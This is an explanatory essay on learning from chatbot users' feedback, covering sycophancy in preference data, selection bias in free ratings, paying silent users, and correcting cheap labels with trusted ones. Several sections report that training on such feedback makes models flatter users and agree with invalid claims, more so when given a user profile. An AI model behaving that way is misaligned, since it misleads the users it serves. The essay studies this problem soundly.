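The team trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. All four improved on a test of instruction-following scored by a program, but by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Gains were larger on some tests scored by AI judges. The smallest model gained 8.2 points on one of these, though it got slightly worse at hard problems. So ordinary conversations can improve a model at least modestly without anyone labelling them.

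The team shows that, in an idealised case, this method trains the model to give users what they want. That is useful when a user wants a shorter answer, but if the tenant insists on a legal deadline that doesn't exist, the model may learn to agree with her.

### Is sycophancy caused by lack of pay?

Paid raters also favour agreeable answers, so the flattery in these examples may not be a result of users giving feedback for free. A 2023 study by Sharma and others examined comparisons that crowd workers had made for Anthropic. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises it, the workers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

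*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared paid and unpaid judges more directly. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and checked whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

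| Who judged | All claims | Contested claims about morals or relationships | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers (paid) | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Arena's visitors (unpaid) | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment's annotators (paid) | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, Anthropic's paid workers favoured agreement slightly more than Arena's unpaid visitors did, and the gap between the two paid groups was much larger. Lack of pay therefore can't be the main explanation for a general preference for agreement. But when users were wrong about a moral question or a relationship, Arena's visitors favoured agreement far more than either paid group did.

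Pay may not explain that difference either, because the three groups judged different conversations, with answers from different models. Anthropic's workers had to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, while Community Alignment was designed to record a range of values. Some figures for particular kinds of claim may also be based on little more than 100 comparisons.

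Training can amplify even a small preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves which kind of bias in the labels makes a reward model score agreement above correctness. It also proposes a form of training that stays as close as possible to ordinary RLHF without making the model more sycophantic than it was before.

Models can learn sycophancy without any new human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI graders told to reward values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the graders' instructions played down those values. The team picked values likely to have this effect, so other instructions might not produce it.

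### What is different about users

Users often judge answers about themselves. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister wants to hear that they were right, while a paid rater reading the same conversation has no stake in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement among Arena's visitors grew from 7.8 points when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 when they were high, while among Anthropic's crowd workers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This would make sense if people want reassurance most about their own serious problems, though the conversations also differed in other ways.

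Users also usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. The Claude users who regretted sending a message could give a more informed rating because they had seen what happened after they sent it. A developer could ask for ratings a few weeks later, though many people wouldn't reply.

Nobody tells users what to look for when they rate an answer. The contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers work from guides that discourage flattery, but a user can click a thumb icon because the answer is correct, kind or funny. Without paying users, a developer could ask them a more specific question, such as whether the answer pointed out a problem they had missed.

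Finally, the chatbot may have a lot of information about the user who will judge it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about its annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it can learn what works on a particular kind of person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question made them agree inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average, without further training.

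Paying users for their ratings would change none of this. A user who earned ten cents per rating would still be judging praise for their own business plan, seconds after reading it, from a chatbot that might remember how much the plan meant to them. They might well click thumbs-up too.

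## When is a small paid sample worth more than a large amount of free feedback?

If users rate 1% of 10 million chatbot answers, the developer gets 100,000 free ratings. Paying people to judge 400 answers can still give a better estimate of how satisfied users are, because the accuracy of the estimate depends less on the number of ratings than on whether their errors cancel out.

### Careless labels and biased labels

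In the example of the landlord's deposit, 73% of people who read both answers prefer answer 1. Suppose 40% of raters don't read them. They might guess, or they might all pick answer 2 because it is longer. The table shows the expected share of votes for answer 1 and the range it would fall in 95% of the time.

| Raters who don't read | Share for answer 1 | Range with 100 labels | Range with 10,000 labels |
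|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 64–82% | 72–74% |
| 40%, who guess | 64% | 54–73% | 63–65% |
| 40%, who pick the longer answer | 44% | 34–54% | 43–45% |

Guessing pulls answer 1's share towards 50% but never past it, so answer 1 stays ahead and more labels make its lead clearer. A developer who knows from golden questions how many raters guess can recover the original 73%, but needs about three times as many labels for an equally precise estimate. But if the inattentive raters all pick the longer answer, answer 2 wins. The developer would still be unsure which answer people prefer after 100 labels, but after 10,000 would be almost certain, incorrectly, that they prefer answer 2.

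Close results are the easiest to reverse. If only 55% of attentive raters preferred answer 1, it would lose once 10% of all raters chose answer 2 just because it was longer.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to pick good answers only has to rank them correctly, and proves that, under certain assumptions, it can learn to do this from noisy labels. Experiments support the claim for random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with a quarter of its training labels randomised chose the better answer in 80% of the pairs on a standard test, where guessing gets half right. With three-quarters randomised, it still chose correctly in 72%, but its accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 68% to 55%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that training followed the predicted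 trend even though noise had reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

Neither experiment made the noise depend on how hard the answers were to read. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues, however, that real raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models can memorise wrong labels. Guessing more often on some answers than on others can also reverse the ranking of two answers that nobody compares directly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to some third answer, while 73% of those who read a long answer prefer it to the same third answer. If 60% of raters give up on the long answer and guess, its share falls to 59%. The reward model then scores it just below the short one, and adding more raters who guess as often would not correct this.

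Raters who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that sustained stress could shift many raters' preferences in one direction, for example towards answers that quickly validate feelings. Even a weak correlation between raters' errors matters. If the errors of 50 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging their ratings is only about as good as averaging those of eight or nine independent raters.

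### Choosing the labels that raters agree on

A developer could try to avoid bad labels by keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on a simulated walking robot. Paid crowd workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt at standing, walking or running, with 50 people judging each pair. The team trained the robot on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

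| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the most agreement did barely better than random pairs on running and worse on the other two tasks. This may be because raters agree most on easy pairs, which teach the robot little about difficult ones. Agreement still matters, since the pairs with the least agreement did worst on all three tasks.

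The test used a single round of feedback with only 173 usable pairs, so the high-agreement and low-agreement sets shared 27 of them. It also compared pairs rather than people, so it doesn't show that careful raters are no better than careless ones. A video of a robot falling over is easier to judge than tax advice, so the result may not hold for harder judgments. Still, it is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of how useful labels are.

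### How much are 100,000 free ratings worth?

With free ratings, the main worry is who chooses to respond. The nonresponse formula gives the error if the developer knows what silent users think. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error in a way that separates the quality of the data from its quantity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of answers that users rate, σ is the standard deviation of their opinions, and ρ is the correlation between responding and having a favourable opinion. ρ is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, and negative if dissatisfied users respond more often. The formula is exact for any sample, as long as people report their opinions truthfully.

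Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of 10 million answers and rate 1% of the 10 million. Then σ is 0.4 and the middle term is √99, or about 9.95. If ρ is −0.05, the error is −0.05 × 9.95 × 0.4, or about −0.20, so the ratings show 60% approval instead of 80%. A random sample of n answers has a typical error of σ/√n, which is also 0.20 when n is 4. For estimating the average, the 100,000 ratings are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of four.

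| Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | ρ | Approval in the ratings | Worth in random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 80% | 100,000 |
| 0.975% | 1.1% | −0.005 | 78% | about 400 |
| 0.75% | 2% | −0.05 | 60% | about 4 |

In the middle row, dissatisfied users are only 13% more likely to respond than satisfied ones, yet the ratings lose more than 99% of their value. The ratings would be worth as much as 1,000 random answers only if that difference were no more than about 8%.

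Meng found that in a large American survey before the 2016 presidential election, people who planned to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it, a correlation of about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would estimate Trump's support no better than answers from about 400 randomly chosen voters.

The usual margin of error doesn't account for this bias. For 100,000 ratings with 60% approval, the margin is only 0.3 points, although the true figure is 20 points away. If the chatbot's traffic grew tenfold and users kept the same habits, the margin would shrink but the 20-point error would remain. The developer can't estimate ρ from the ratings either, because they include nothing from users who didn't leave one.

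### Vaccine surveys that were too large to doubt

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used official records to measure this kind of error in three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. One got about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and another, run by the US Census Bureau, got about 75,000 every two weeks. By May 2021, the first overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the second by 14. The third survey, from the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents at a time and was about four points too high. For one period in April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

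The small survey probably did better because Ipsos recruited its panel by inviting people at random postal addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. A vendor's pool of 1,000 raters who signed up for paid work would not have this advantage.

A developer may not need an accurate average if the ratings still rank models correctly. Bradley and colleagues checked how well the two large surveys ranked the American states by vaccination rate. In March, their rankings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the official ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. By May, this had risen to between 0.7 and 0.8, even though the surveys' national averages had become less accurate. A biased sample can still give a useful ranking, but nobody could have known when to trust these rankings without the official figures.

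### When a biased sample keeps the right order

Meng's identity is about averages. He notes that measuring data quality for most other purposes is an open problem. Reward models learn differences between answers, so the identity applies to them only by analogy. A bias that affects all answers equally can leave those differences intact.

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an honest verdict on their business plan and 70% with a flattering one:

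| Who responds | Approval of the honest verdict | Approval of the flattering verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 70% |
| 0.75% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users | 60% | 47% |
| The same, except that 2% of users who liked the flattery respond | 60% | 70% |

In the second row, the ratings are too low for both verdicts, but the honest one is still rated higher. A reward model that converts these percentages into Bradley-Terry scores would even find the right gap between them. In the third row, the flattering verdict is rated higher because it makes satisfied users more likely to click. The hearts on Meta's chatbot were biased in the same way as the third row, since people gave them more readily to certain kinds of message, such as goodbyes.

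### Paying some of the silent users

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to correct free ratings without collecting ratings from anyone else. They cite a live AI system in which the estimated share of good answers was 34% based on raw ratings and 83% after correction. To test their own correction, they used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored and simulated users who were more likely to respond when dissatisfied. About 62% of the answers were good, but the estimate from the raw ratings was 26%. Adjusting for each conversation's topic raised it only to 36–38%.

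The estimate reached 55% once they added assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, but these assumptions were close to the ones that had generated the simulated ratings. The two researchers, who work at Cisco, say an operator can get these response rates from its feedback counts, but the counts alone aren't enough. If 40% of thumbs point down, 40% of users may be dissatisfied, or only 20% may be if they respond 2.7 times as often as satisfied users.

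To tell these apart, the developer has to hear from users who stayed silent. Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946), showed how to do this at the lowest cost for a given precision. A researcher first posts a cheap questionnaire to everyone in a sample, then sends interviewers to a random subset of the people who don't reply. A developer could use the thumb buttons as the questionnaire and pay a random subset of the silent users for their opinion. If f is the share who respond unpaid, then

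estimate = f × approval among unpaid responders + (1 − f) × approval in the paid sample

Suppose 5% of users give ratings for free and 80% of them approve, while a paid sample of the rest shows 60% approval. Estimated approval among all users is then 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 60, or 61%, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points if the paid sample has 400 people. If the developer ignored the free ratings and paid 400 users chosen from everyone, the margin would be about 4.8 points, so the free ratings hardly improve the estimate when so few people give them.

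*Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, by Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, reports that survey organisations still use this method. According to a methods report by NORC, an American research organisation, the Census Bureau used it for the American Community Survey. The bureau tried to reach households by post and then by telephone, and pursued only a subsample of those it hadn't reached.

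### What if they still don't answer?

The formula assumes that everyone in the paid sample responds. *GenPopWeb2*, a review by Bosch, Calderwood and Gaia (2024) of ways to raise response rates in online surveys, describes a study of businesses in which the best combination of invitation and reminder got a response rate of about 20%, and the worst about 6%. If only a fifth of the silent chatbot users accept the developer's offer, 76% of all users remain silent. The true approval rate among all users is then 46% if 40% of those who remain silent approve, and 76% if 80% of them do. The estimate of 61% could be right, but the paid sample provides little evidence for it. Raising the payment may not help, since in the Norwegian survey higher payments brought in people who were even less like the non-participants.

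Payment may also change what people say. Gratitude for the money might, for example, raise measured approval from 50% to 60%. To test for this, the developer can ask people to answer unpaid, then give a random half of them an unexpected payment before they answer and compare the two groups. If the paid survey comes a week after the conversation, a user who asked for help recovering a deposit may rate the advice by whether the landlord returned it. Such ratings are hard to combine with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that other users gave right away.

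If the developer regularly offers $5 to people who don't click, some users could also learn to stop clicking in the hope of getting it. Rare, unannounced offers would limit this.

### Who should answer which question?

Even a perfect sample of users can only show what users think. If most people enjoy flattery, paying users who don't volunteer feedback will produce an accurate count of how many enjoy it. For other questions, the developer needs paid raters who have more time or no stake in the answer.

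| Question | Best source | How the other source can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the legal deadline right? | Paid experts who can look it up | Users report deadlines that turned out to be wrong |
| Did the advice suit the tenant's situation? | The tenant | Experts check whether a satisfied tenant has been misled |
| Is the chatbot flattering people? | Paid raters who aren't part of the conversation | Users say weeks later whether they regret taking the advice |
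| What has gone wrong that nobody expected? | Users who complain | Paid raters measure how common the problem is |

The last row matters because complaints help find problems but are a poor measure of how common they are. Suppose users complain about 1% of conversations, and paid raters find an invented statute in half of those. The raters also check a random sample of the other 99% and find one in 2% of those. Invented statutes then affect about 2.5% of all conversations, far below the 50% rate among complaints, and most occur in conversations nobody complained about.

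Developers can also use AI graders as a cheap check, but users may know things that the graders miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a large model choose between corrected and uncorrected answers written by a smaller one. It chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the same error with or without feedback, but only 72% when it needed feedback to fix the error. AI labels are therefore likely to be least reliable where a user's complaint adds the most information.

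### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

Instead of choosing between a small trusted sample and a large cheap one, a developer can use the first to correct the second. Prediction-powered inference does this for averages. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

estimate = average of the cheap labels − their average error on the trusted sample

Suppose a developer trains a model on free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and uses it to predict whether users were satisfied with each of 100,000 answers. The model predicts that 75% were. The developer then picks 500 of these answers at random and pays the users who received them to say whether they were satisfied. The model predicts 76% satisfaction for this sample, but only 62% of the users say they were satisfied. The model overestimates satisfaction by 14 points on the sample, so the corrected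 estimate for all 100,000 answers is 61%. This correction works on average however biased the model is, provided that the 500 are a random sample and the users respond truthfully.

The cheap labels help more when they are wrong less often. If the model and the users disagree on 20% of the 500 answers, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.3 from the paid answers alone. If they disagree on 6%, it falls to about 2.1 points, which would otherwise take four times as many paid answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) adds an adjustable weight on the cheap labels, so developers can rely on them less when they predict people's answers badly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to ranking models, including cases where earlier votes determine which pair people see next.

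Training is harder, because the developer has to correct thousands of small adjustments to a model instead of one average. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that a correction that removes all the bias almost always remains limited by the number of human labels, however many cheap ones the developer adds. They accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. With a practically unlimited supply of cheap labels, the best weight on the human correction is

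a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the bias from the cheap labels, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in the human signal that the cheap labels can't predict. If B² is 0.02 and S is 1, the weight on the human labels is 0.5 with 50 of them and 0.91 with 500. If the cheap labels are unbiased, the weight is zero and the human labels add nothing.

Frankel and colleagues simulated training on 50 human labels and 5,000 cheap ones. When the cheap labels were fairly accurate, their method did almost as well as training on the cheap labels alone and better than training on the human labels alone. Its accuracy declined gradually as the cheap labels became more biased. But the method has to estimate that bias from very few human labels. If the cheap labels are wrong only for a vulnerable 2% of users, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

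### Costs and objections

Every method of this kind moves the cheap labels closer to the trusted ones, even where the trusted ones are wrong. If the paid raters are hurried and favour long answers, the correction will add a preference for length to 100,000 labels that may not have had one. Selecting the answers at random doesn't prevent this. The developer also has to choose the right people to judge them and give them enough time.

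Contacting users who left no feedback also intrudes on their privacy. A tenant who ignored the thumb buttons may not want a message asking how the dispute with her landlord went, and people with the most sensitive conversations may be the most likely to refuse to answer.

The price of a paid sample depends on how much the developer wants to know. At $5 an answer, 400 answers cost $2,000, a small price for learning that approval is 61% rather than 80%. But a reward model has to score answers on every subject, and the bias may differ between subjects. Collecting 400 answers for each of 50 subjects in each of ten languages would cost $1 million, and halving the margin of error would quadruple that. Free ratings cover all of those subjects at once, even if they cover them badly. Paid samples are most worthwhile on subjects such as medicine or law, where a satisfied user may be wrong and the mistake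 is serious.
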